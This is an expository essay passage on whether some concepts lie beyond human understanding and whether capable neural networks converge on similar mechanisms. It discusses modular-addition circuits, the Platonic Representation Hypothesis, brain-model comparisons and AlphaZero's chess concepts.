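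The limit applies to any mind, however large, that works with finite sequences of symbols. It would matter to Wolpert's case only if some of these indescribable rules were important in the physical world and another kind of mind could use them. Any mind may also have good reasons to use separate symbols. Wolfram suggests that a thought can survive changes in a brain, or transfer to another brain, only as robust units such as words. We can correct a misspelt word because few other words are close to it, whereas small errors in a continuously varying signal are much harder to detect.

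Wolpert could reply that a mind confined to symbols would of course think this, but he could say the same about any objection. He accepts that his own essay, as a finite sequence of symbols, may be incomplete. He compares his position with that of mathematicians, who trust their theorems although they can't prove that mathematics as a whole is free of contradictions.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

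In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work for the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor mentions that we may not be smart enough to explain consciousness, or may be smart in the wrong way. He adds that these may be the same shortcoming. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that neither one limits what humans can understand.

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. He says that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He argues that our brains and computers are already universal, able to carry out any computation that another mind can, given enough time and storage. He also holds that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that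 another mind can explain, even if that mind is faster or remembers more.

A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess works through AlphaZero's network by hand. The main body of the network uses nearly all of its 24 million parameters once for each of the 64 squares, so one position takes about 1.5 billion multiplications. At one per second, this would take nearly 50 years. The person would end up with a probability for every move, but however fast they worked or however much paper they had, they wouldn't know that the numbers had anything to do with a game.

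In his interview on Conversations with Tyler (2021), Deutsch says that understanding is always a matter of having explanations, so he doesn't equate it with computation. The universality of computers therefore can't establish his conclusion. The claim that humans can also explain everything that can be explained is a separate conjecture and needs its own support.

He supports it by arguing that a barrier to understanding would be logically equivalent to the supernatural. Whatever was beyond the barrier could affect us, and for us it might as well be the will of Zeus. But McGinn's example of the monkey suggests that a limit in the observer doesn't make the thing observed supernatural, since electrons follow physical laws whether or not monkeys can understand them.

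Deutsch could answer that monkeys are a poor model for us because they don't understand anything. In the interview, he describes the primatologist Richard Byrne's observations of wild gorillas, which copy one another to learn complicated hand movements for getting at food. Some have an injured thumb that makes one of the movements useless, but they still make it every time. Deutsch infers that they don't know what the movement is for. If understanding is all or nothing, no animal is an example of a mind that understands some things and can never understand others.

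A single habit is weak evidence that gorillas understand nothing. McGinn's comparison of us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity is harder to dismiss, because five-year-olds do ask for explanations and understand some of them. They may fail at relativity only because they haven't learned enough, which would be consistent with Deutsch's view. But if they also need an adult's larger working memory, then a mind that can explain some things may still lack the capacity to understand others.

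We can store a hundred facts on paper, but we can't think about all of them at once. We get round this by abstraction, for example by grouping lions and tigers as big cats and treating them as one item. Much of the dispute depends on whether abstraction can always make an explanation small enough for us to manage. Wolfram expects larger brains to handle more concepts and reach further abstractions. He also reports that most higher abstractions don't feel different in structure once he has understood them. This favours Deutsch, but Wolfram can only report on abstractions that a human has understood.

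*Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a column in Scientific American, objects that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This is a reason not to take complete understanding for granted, but it doesn't show where our limits are, since people have learned a good deal about black holes.

Deutsch's claim is also weaker than it first sounds. When his interviewer, Tyler Cowen, said that he would never understand the distribution of the prime numbers, Deutsch agreed that nobody understands anything fully. He claims only that we can always understand more. But endless progress could still leave permanent gaps, just as someone could list even numbers forever without reaching an odd one.

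### Minds that we might not recognise

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could never have grounds for thinking that someone's concepts were wholly alien. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) ties having concepts to having a language. Two languages express the same concepts if we can translate one into the other. To regard sounds as speech, we have to credit the speaker with specific beliefs and intentions, and Davidson thinks we can hardly do that unless we can translate the words. So if we can't translate any of the sounds someone makes, we have no good reason to call them a language.

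Davidson considers a possible way round this, in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Donald Davidson concluded that we could never be justified in deciding that someone else's concepts or beliefs differ radically from ours. A realist such as McGinn can accept this and still hold that minds with such concepts may exist, since reality may contain things for which we could never have evidence.

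Davidson's argument also leaves room for intelligence that we can recognise without translating anything, as long as we know what counts as success. We can tell that AlphaZero is competent because it wins. If an unknown machine returned the prime factors of every large number we gave it, we could check its answers by multiplying, even if its internal states corresponded to no human concept.

We would find it much harder to recognise intelligence in a system whose goals we couldn't identify, or one that had none. Wolfram argues in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that such systems are all around us. Under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of a brain. He therefore counts the swirling atmosphere of a planet as intelligent, and argues that it seems alien because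 we see no purposes like ours in it.

The principle is a broad, unproven hypothesis based largely on Wolfram's experiments with simple programs. It would be less plausible if many natural systems with complex behaviour turned out to be incapable of general computation. Even if true, it concerns how complicated a process is, not whether the process achieves anything. On Legg and Hutter's definition, a storm's complexity counts towards intelligence only if it helps the storm reach goals in many environments. Wolfram draws a similar distinction in his essay on bigger brains. He says that brains do something narrower than computation in general, which is to reduce a mass of sensory input to a few decisions about what to do next. The weather isn't intelligent if we reserve the word for that.

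In *Conscious exotica*, a 2016 essay that RealClearBooks reprinted in part in 2020, Shanahan asks how far we could recognise consciousness in unfamiliar beings. He maps beings by how human-like their behaviour is and by their capacity for consciousness. People are high on both, and a brick would be at the bottom of both. Conscious exotica are beings with a large capacity for consciousness whose behaviour is very unlike ours.

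The map has no axis for intelligence, and Shanahan tends to think human-level intelligence doesn't require consciousness. A brilliant machine with no experiences could therefore score low on the consciousness axis. The map also places beings by their behaviour, regardless of their makeup. Shanahan has since described chatbots as exotic because of their makeup, although they would score high for human-like behaviour.

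The less a being resembles us, the harder it is to say whether it is conscious. Shanahan questions whether there always has to be a right answer, though there seems to be one in a way there needn't be when we ask whether a painting is beautiful. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he wants us to look at how people actually use the language of consciousness. A test that reliably detected consciousness, regardless of how a being behaved or how we talked about it, would count against his view.

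### What could prove each side wrong

If someone explained how the brain produces consciousness in a way that people could understand, that would refute McGinn. Deutsch's claim is harder to test, because someone may yet solve any problem that baffles people now. A teaching experiment would be more informative. Suppose an AI used a theory to make predictions that no human theory could match, and other AI systems learned the theory from its lessons, but no person did, even after decades of study with every available tool. Deutsch could blame the lessons, but this would become less convincing the longer people failed. The other systems must succeed for the test to work, because their success would show that there was something to teach, which may not be true of the colouring proof.

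If people learned the theory, that would be evidence against a limit on human understanding in that one area. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, but people invented the rules of chess and know them completely.

Evidence against Davidson would have to come from messages that we couldn't translate but had good reason to call speech. If two machines exchanged signals and solved problems together that neither could solve alone, but failed whenever we scrambled the signals, this would show that the signals carried information. Davidson could reply that language requires more than that, since a thermostat's signals carry information too. He could add that if we learned which signals went with which problems, we would have begun to translate them. His claim is mainly about what we mean by "language", so an experiment is unlikely to refute it.

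Wolpert suggests that we might learn about our limits from whales, extraterrestrials, genetically engineered descendants or AI systems. He also expects AI systems to move beyond human mathematics when they start writing contracts with one another as programs, because no general method can predict what every program will do. But this limit applies to ordinary computers as much as to people, so it doesn't give AI systems an advantage.

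If minds far more capable than ours told us that we could conceive of everything, this would be evidence against Wolpert. If they told us that some things were beyond our conception, we couldn't understand their examples, and could only check whether the predictions they based on those examples came true.

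## Whether capable systems come to work alike

We can't study minds far more capable than ours, but we can compare the mechanisms of networks trained separately for the same job. If these mechanisms are consistently alike, capable systems may take only a few forms. Nobody can follow every calculation in a large model, so researchers have closely studied one task that is small enough to follow almost completely.

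### Addition on a clock face

The task is the kind of addition we use to tell the time. Nine hours after 8 o'clock it is 5 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing the sum by 12 and keeping the remainder.

Adding angles gives the same answer. The hours are 30 degrees apart on a clock face, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 9 is at 270. They add up to 510 degrees, which is a full turn plus 150 degrees. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the sum lands at 150 degrees, the position of 5, without a separate step to find the remainder.

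A network can do this by storing each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. Two identities from school trigonometry then produce the point for the combined angle:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

The point for 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and the point for 9 is (0, −1). The identities give (−0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 150 degrees. The network compares this point with those of all twelve possible answers and gives 5 the highest score.

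In 2023 Neel Nanda and others found this method in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts that they trained it on only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually added the other 70% perfectly. Nobody had given the network the information that the numbers form a circle. This looked like good evidence that training leads networks to the method a mathematician would choose.

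Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many used a different method from Nanda's. They called Nanda's method the clock and the new one the pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle, but the pizza method takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles.

On a twelve-hour clock, 8 and 9 add up to 5, as do 7 and 10, and 6 and 11. The point halfway between the numbers in each of these pairs lies in the same direction from the centre, 255 degrees clockwise from 12. For 0 and 5, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3, the halfway points lie in the opposite direction, at 75 degrees. The halfway points for all pairs that add up to 5 are therefore on one line through the centre. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the point is on, much like finding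 the right slice of a pizza.

The pizza method fails for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The points halfway between 1 and 7 and halfway between 2 and 8 are both the centre, which lies on all twelve lines. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and small errors then matter a great deal. The networks get round this by using several circles with different spacings. On a circle with the 59 numbers in order, 0 and 29 are 177 degrees apart. On a circle where each number is turned twice as far, they are only 6 degrees apart. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, accuracy was 33% with a single circle and 91% with three.

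This weakness helped them to tell the methods apart. Let $w$ be the angle between neighbouring numbers. For the inputs $a$ and $b$, the two methods give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 for any inputs. The pizza method gives it 0.97 when the inputs are 8 and 9, 0.26 when they are 3 and 8, and 0 when they are 1 and 7. In a network that seemed to use the pizza method, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula accounted for 75%.

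The method a network learned depended on its design. The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with a component called attention. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention, and found that they switched sharply from the pizza method to the clock method as attention increased. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched.

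Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles by a strict standard. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and some of these networks also got every test answer right. This suggests that even a very simple task has a surprising variety of solutions.

### One algorithm or two

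Two papers from 2025 dispute that conclusion. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split one sum into smaller ones. To add 8 and 9 modulo 12, we can add their remainders after dividing by 4 and by 3. Dividing by 4 leaves 0 and 1, which add up to 1. Dividing by 3 leaves 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The answer is 5, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 4 and 2 when divided by 3.

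The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split exactly. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use an approximate version instead. Each group of neurons works with one spacing of the circle and responds to a set of answers that lie close together on it. Only the right answer scores highly with every group. They predict that the number of spacings a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this in transformers of both designs and in simpler networks.

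They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs for breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting the nearest ones first. One program may keep its records in a queue and the other in a linked list, but both carry out the same algorithm. On this account, the clock and the pizza share a general plan but differ in detail.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that even the details are the same. They trained hundreds of networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had released, a supposed clock and a supposed pizza. They analysed all the neurons with the same spacing together, just after the attention step. There, a clock should place every pair of numbers on the rim of a circle, whereas a pizza's halfway points should fill a disc. Both of the released networks had a disc. The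 paper concludes that clocks are possible in theory but don't arise naturally.

The two sets of measurements don't necessarily conflict. Zhong and colleagues mainly studied a network's outputs and how they respond to changes in the inputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied an intermediate step. Their proof also assumes that each neuron's response to each number follows a simple wave. They confirmed this in their own networks, but it may not hold in the networks that arranged the numbers along lines or other curves.

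Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a design that keeps the two input numbers separate for longer. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four coordinates here instead of the disc's two. They count this as the same kind of solution because the disc is a projection of the torus, like a shadow. That is a generous standard, since objects with different shapes, such as a ball and a coin, can have the same projection.

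Researchers still describe the results differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) treats clocks and pizzas as distinct solutions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies multiplication, cites the two as proof that one task can have several algorithms. It also cites the work that unifies them.

The number of ways networks perform modular addition depends on how finely we distinguish mechanisms. There may be only one general plan, but the first layer forms at least two shapes, the disc and the torus, and almost every training run produces new exact parameters. Repairing a network requires the fine distinctions, but the general plan may be enough for someone asking whether competence forces minds into a few forms. The claim that capable systems converge therefore has no definite meaning until we specify the level of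 description. Modular addition may also exaggerate convergence, because its exact mathematical structure favours a few efficient methods, and most tasks have no such structure.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can't yet take large models apart in this way, so they compare representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode a network's inputs. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato, who compared the things we see to shadows of a more fundamental world. A related idea, that the world itself favours certain "natural abstractions", has attracted researchers who want to design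 safe systems.

Huh and his co-authors compared which inputs each network treats as similar. Comparing two representations number by number wouldn't work, because one may have 1,000 numbers per input and the other 4,000, in no matching order. Suppose a picture model receives photographs of five things, a language model receives captions of the same photographs, and each places the five things on a line (real models use thousands of dimensions).

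| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Position in the language model | 0 | 20 | 22 | 100 | 101 |

In both models, the nearest neighbour of the cat is the dog, the horse's is also the dog, and the car and the lorry are each other's. The models disagree only about the dog, whose nearest neighbour is the cat in the picture model and the horse in the language model. They agree on four items out of five, so the score is 0.8. In general, the measure takes the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of $n$ items in both models and averages the share that they have in common:

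$$S = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i \cap B_i|$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in one model, and $B_i$ is the corresponding set in the other. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.25 in this example. The score depends only on which items are neighbours. The cat is 20 times as far from the dog in the language model as in the picture model, but this doesn't affect the cat's contribution.

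Huh and his co-authors found that more capable picture and language models had more neighbours in common, but the strength of this trend depended on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the original paper reported only a very weak trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the strength of the similarities between all pairs of items.

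The hypothesis also rests on three theoretical arguments. One is that every task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so a network that performs many tasks has fewer available. This reasoning is sound, and scoring more of the alarm's situations reduced the number of tied behaviours in the same way. But a task constrains a network's mechanism only through the behaviour that mechanism produces. Networks with discs and networks with tori can both add perfectly, so setting more sums wouldn't rule out either kind.

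Another argument for convergence is that larger networks can produce more functions. If there is a best representation, two large networks are more likely to be able to reach it, whereas two small ones may end up with different approximations of it. But a larger network can also produce more of the alternatives, so its size alone doesn't determine which one training finds.

Simplicity bias might lead separate networks to the same representation, because training would favour the simplest of those that can perform the task. Mingard and colleagues found a bias towards simple functions, but their networks still learned many different ones. Even if networks did become alike, they could all have learned the same simple shortcut rather than a more accurate picture of the world.

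### Correcting for chance

Some of the measured similarity may be due to the models' size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is by having wider representations. In a very wide random representation, items lie at nearly equal distances from one another, so two such representations look similar even if they are unrelated. For measures such as CKA, the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items.

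Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the highest score that arises by chance will usually be higher for the deeper pair.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They match one model's pictures with the wrong captions, so that a cat may go with the description of a lorry, and calculate the score again. After many shuffles, they take a high value that chance rarely exceeds, such as the level that only 5% of the scores pass, and use it as the new zero. If $s$ is the observed score, $c$ is this threshold and the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

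$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s - c}{1 - c}\right)$$

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the apparent increase disappears.

After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely vanished for global measures such as CKA. The similarity in nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only in which inputs they represent as close together.

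*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the table, both models link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car, and car to lorry, although the lengths of these links differ greatly between the models.

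Across picture and language models, You et al. found that more capable models shared more neighbours and more links of the tree, even after calibration. They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. As they made this penalty stricter, the similarity fell and the trend flattened. They conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

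The stricter settings are very demanding. At the middle one, a difference of 1% in the length of a link removes more than 60% of its weight. Any two models with a little random variation would score low on such a test, so the fall in scores isn't surprising. The flattening of the trend is more informative, though a trend is harder to see when all the scores are low.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) criticises both papers. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models studied, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the supposedly global comparison of trees mostly repeats the local comparison of nearest neighbours.

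Shi and colleagues object that the calibration used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a real trend. The shuffled scores also use the highest result from any pair of layers, so one layer with a high chance score can raise the threshold for the whole model, even if the real agreement is in a different layer. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without looking at how well the models agreed. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. This reopens the question of whether models converge globally, though it doesn't establish that they do.

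Koepke and others (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses when the test includes many more items. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the test becoming finer. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stays fairly stable. So two models may both place cats near dogs but differ in which of a thousand cats they place closest together.

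Shi and colleagues rank these measures by strictness, so two models can pass a weak test and fail a stricter one. The best-supported result is a weak form of convergence, in which more capable picture and language models match more closely in which things they treat as similar, at a moderately coarse scale. It remains uncertain whether they also converge in finer or more global respects.

### Shared reality or shared data

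Even this agreement may come from the training data as well as from the world. Many language models learn from overlapping collections of text. Image models learn from photographs people chose to take, and often from captions people wrote. Both kinds of model may represent cats and dogs as similar because cats and dogs are both four-legged animals, or because people write about their pets and photograph them in similar settings.

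Bangachev and colleagues found that pairs of language models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. They attribute this to sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the error. This fits the idea that models approach the same target as they see more data. But the target could be the statistics of human writing rather than the structure of the world, because both would produce this pattern. Bangachev and colleagues regard the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but see no consensus on what the models are converging on.

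Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic difficulty, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The pattern might stand for dogs, with occasional mistakes, or for anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. Its correlation with what the system sees can't settle which. A second system with the same pattern has the same ambiguity, so agreement between the two doesn't show what the pattern stands for.

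In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of the level during training, so two agents could have had matching representations that stood equally well for the coin or the end of the level. Landau and Keren argue that we have to examine how the rest of a system uses a representation, and how this use contributes to success or failure. Moving the coin was a test of this kind, because it revealed which feature guided the agents' behaviour.

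### Comparisons with brains

A resemblance between brains and artificial networks would be stronger evidence of convergence than a resemblance among the networks, because evolution and experience shaped brains without gradient descent on web pages. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared brain scans with language models. In most of them, people and a model received the same text or speech. The researchers then predicted the activity in each part of the brain from a weighted sum of the model's internal values. The correlation between the predicted and measured activity is called the model's brain score.

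Several studies found higher scores for larger models. In one, the score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size raised it by the same amount. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as requests, raised the score by 6% on average in one study but had no significant effect in another that controlled for size. López-Cardona and colleagues read the evidence as support for the Platonic hypothesis, although they say neither size nor skill at prediction fully explains the similarity.

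Other results in their review weaken the case. Lin and others compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After they controlled for the number of internal values, larger models no longer matched the brain better, and the contribution of training may even have shrunk with size. Wide models give researchers more values to fit the scans with, a problem close to the one Gröger and colleagues found in comparisons between networks. Hosseini and others found that 100 million words of training, about as much language as a child might encounter, was enough for nearly the highest brain scores. Models trained on billions of words predicted text better but matched the brain no more closely.

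A language model can also have a high brain score and still use a different mechanism from the brain. For the networks that learned modular addition, adding a point's four coordinates on the torus in pairs gives its position on the disc. The torus would therefore predict the disc perfectly, but the disc wouldn't predict the torus, because different pairs of numbers can have the same total. Similarly, a language model may contain the information that a brain region uses without organising it as the brain does.

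Shared data probably explains part of the similarity. The people in the scanner were processing human language, and the models had learned from text written by people. A model that predicts such text well has to pick up distinctions that matter to its writers, such as who did what to whom. Similar activity in response to stories is therefore weak evidence that any capable system would resemble a brain. The evidence would be stronger if a system that had learned without human text or human-selected pictures also resembled one.

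In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in a language model. The term comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s as an account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where it is available to all of them. A resemblance in organisation would be a more interesting form of convergence than a high brain score, because it concerns how information moves through the system, but it doesn't show that a model is conscious.

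Shared data could explain this resemblance only indirectly, since ordinary text doesn't contain a plan of the brain's wiring. People write down one train of thought at a time, and a model may predict their text best by making a few current topics available to all its other processes. The design of transformers is another possible cause, because every layer reads from a common set of values and adds its results to them, which gives the layers a built-in channel for sharing information. To separate these explanations, researchers could look for a workspace in transformers trained on something other than human language, and in networks of a different design trained on text.

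Animals have developed similar abilities without learning from human text. Chimpanzees fish for termites with plant stems, New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs, and some octopuses carry coconut shells to hide in. The ancestors of crows and apes separated about 320 million years ago, and those of octopuses had split off more than 200 million years before that. Their nervous systems are also very different. Crows lack the layered cortex of mammals, and most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms. In *Life's Solution* (2003), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued that such cases show how few good solutions evolution can find, so that something like human intelligence was almost inevitable. Stephen Jay Gould had argued the opposite in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He thought that replaying the history of life from an early point would give a different result because of chance events,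 almost certainly without humans. Conway Morris's examples support convergence in broad abilities more than in mechanisms, and they may be a biased sample, because people notice similarities to themselves more readily than unfamiliar skills. Human-level technology has also arisen only once, which fits Gould's view better. The animals did, however, all evolve in the same physical world, where reaching food and hiding from predators pose similar problems.

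## What systems trained without human examples have found

Board games are a cleaner test of convergence than crows and octopuses. People have studied chess and Go for centuries, and programs have learned both games without seeing a human move. If people and programs arrive at the same idea separately, the rules of the game probably make it a good one. Programs may also find good ideas that people missed, which would show that human play covers only part of what works.

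### Learning from one's own games

In self-play, one program plays both sides. AlphaZero's search can follow only some of the possible lines of play, so it has to choose among them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that the search prefers moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good forecasts so far and that it has rarely tried. In the usual form of the rule, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

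$$Q_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average forecast from the lines that began with $a$, $p_a$ is the network's probability for $a$, and $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$. $N$ is the number of lines tried from this position, and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has tried two moves. One has a probability of 0.8, an average forecast of 0.10 and 90 tries. The other has a probability of 0.2, an average forecast of 0.05 and ten tries. Their values are 0.19 and 0.23, so the search next tries the second move, even though the network gave it a lower probability. If that try produces a higher forecast, the move's average rises and the search returns to it more often. The program can therefore find a good move that its network rated as unlikely.

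The version of AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues studied explored 800 lines of play before each training move. It also added random noise to the network's move probabilities and varied its choices early in the game to keep reaching new positions. The network learns from the moves the search chooses and the results of the games, so it can keep improving as long as the search finds better moves than the network does alone.

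### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, began by learning from human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found good enough rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to acquire the knowledge through machine learning, at first from databases of games and later, in AlphaGo Zero, from self-play alone. Human games soon stopped being an advantage. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that a version called AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017, and that AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 a few months later.

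AlphaZero used the same method, with a separately trained network for each of its three games. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion chess program built on human expertise, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The most famous machine move, however, came from AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played so early. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) reports that AlphaGo's estimated probability of a human professional choosing the move was about one in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines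 had.

Move 37 is weaker evidence of alien thought than AlphaGo's estimate suggests. The estimate measures how rarely people would choose the move, not whether they could understand it. AlphaGo gave similar odds to move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee, a human, played to turn the game in his favour. Within months, professionals were also trying early fifth-line moves. Commentators singled out move 37 from about a thousand in the match because it was so surprising. It is good evidence that habit, a more ordinary kind of limit, had kept strong players from considering a strong move.

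### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it is a better place to look for differences. McGrath and colleagues tested whether its network contained concepts that people use, such as king safety. They recorded the network's internal values for 100,000 positions from human games. For each concept, they looked for a weighted sum of a few of those values that would reproduce the score a human-designed program gives, then tested it on new positions.

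The most striking match was with Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, which combines many such concepts. A weighted sum of the activations halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in that assessment. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

AlphaZero learned chess concepts in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. The number and value of the pieces began to influence its forecasts after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to influence them at about 32,000, and the standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in textbooks. Kramnik, who looked at games between successive versions before he saw any of these measurements, also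 noticed that the program learned the value of pieces first and king safety later.

McGrath and colleagues found that White's first move in chess became more varied over the history of human play but less varied as AlphaZero trained. In recorded human games from before 1800, the first move was about as varied as an even choice among 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, that figure had risen to 3.7. AlphaZero narrowed its 20 possible first moves to the equivalent of seven or eight, though some of that remaining variety comes from the noise in its training games. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero still discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings by itself and played each of them frequently at some stage of training.

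This is substantial evidence of convergence, but the test was biased towards finding it. A search for human concepts can't find any others, and the positions all came from human games. The network might also compute something that is only correlated with king safety in the positions tested. People also invented chess and kept playing it because it suited the way they think, so some of the agreement may come from the game itself.

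Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report less agreement with human concepts in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, whose representations they describe as alien. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar drops for a few concepts in AlphaZero, but they suggested that the network had used the information and then discarded it or stored it in a more complicated form. A person may likewise stop thinking about a threat to their queen once they have chosen a reply.

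### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They started from its plans, comparing the line of play that its search preferred with a line it had considered and judged worse. They looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal values that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the internal values along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along the worse one. Roughly speaking, $v$ is a quality that the better plan has more of. They wanted a direction that used few of the network's values, since a concept should leave out what is irrelevant.

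Many such directions are useless, so each had to pass two tests. Another network had to improve at the relevant positions after training on examples of the concept. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in grandmasters' games.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack with a rook capture on h5. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

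In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles. The share of answers that matched AlphaZero's rose for all four players, from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

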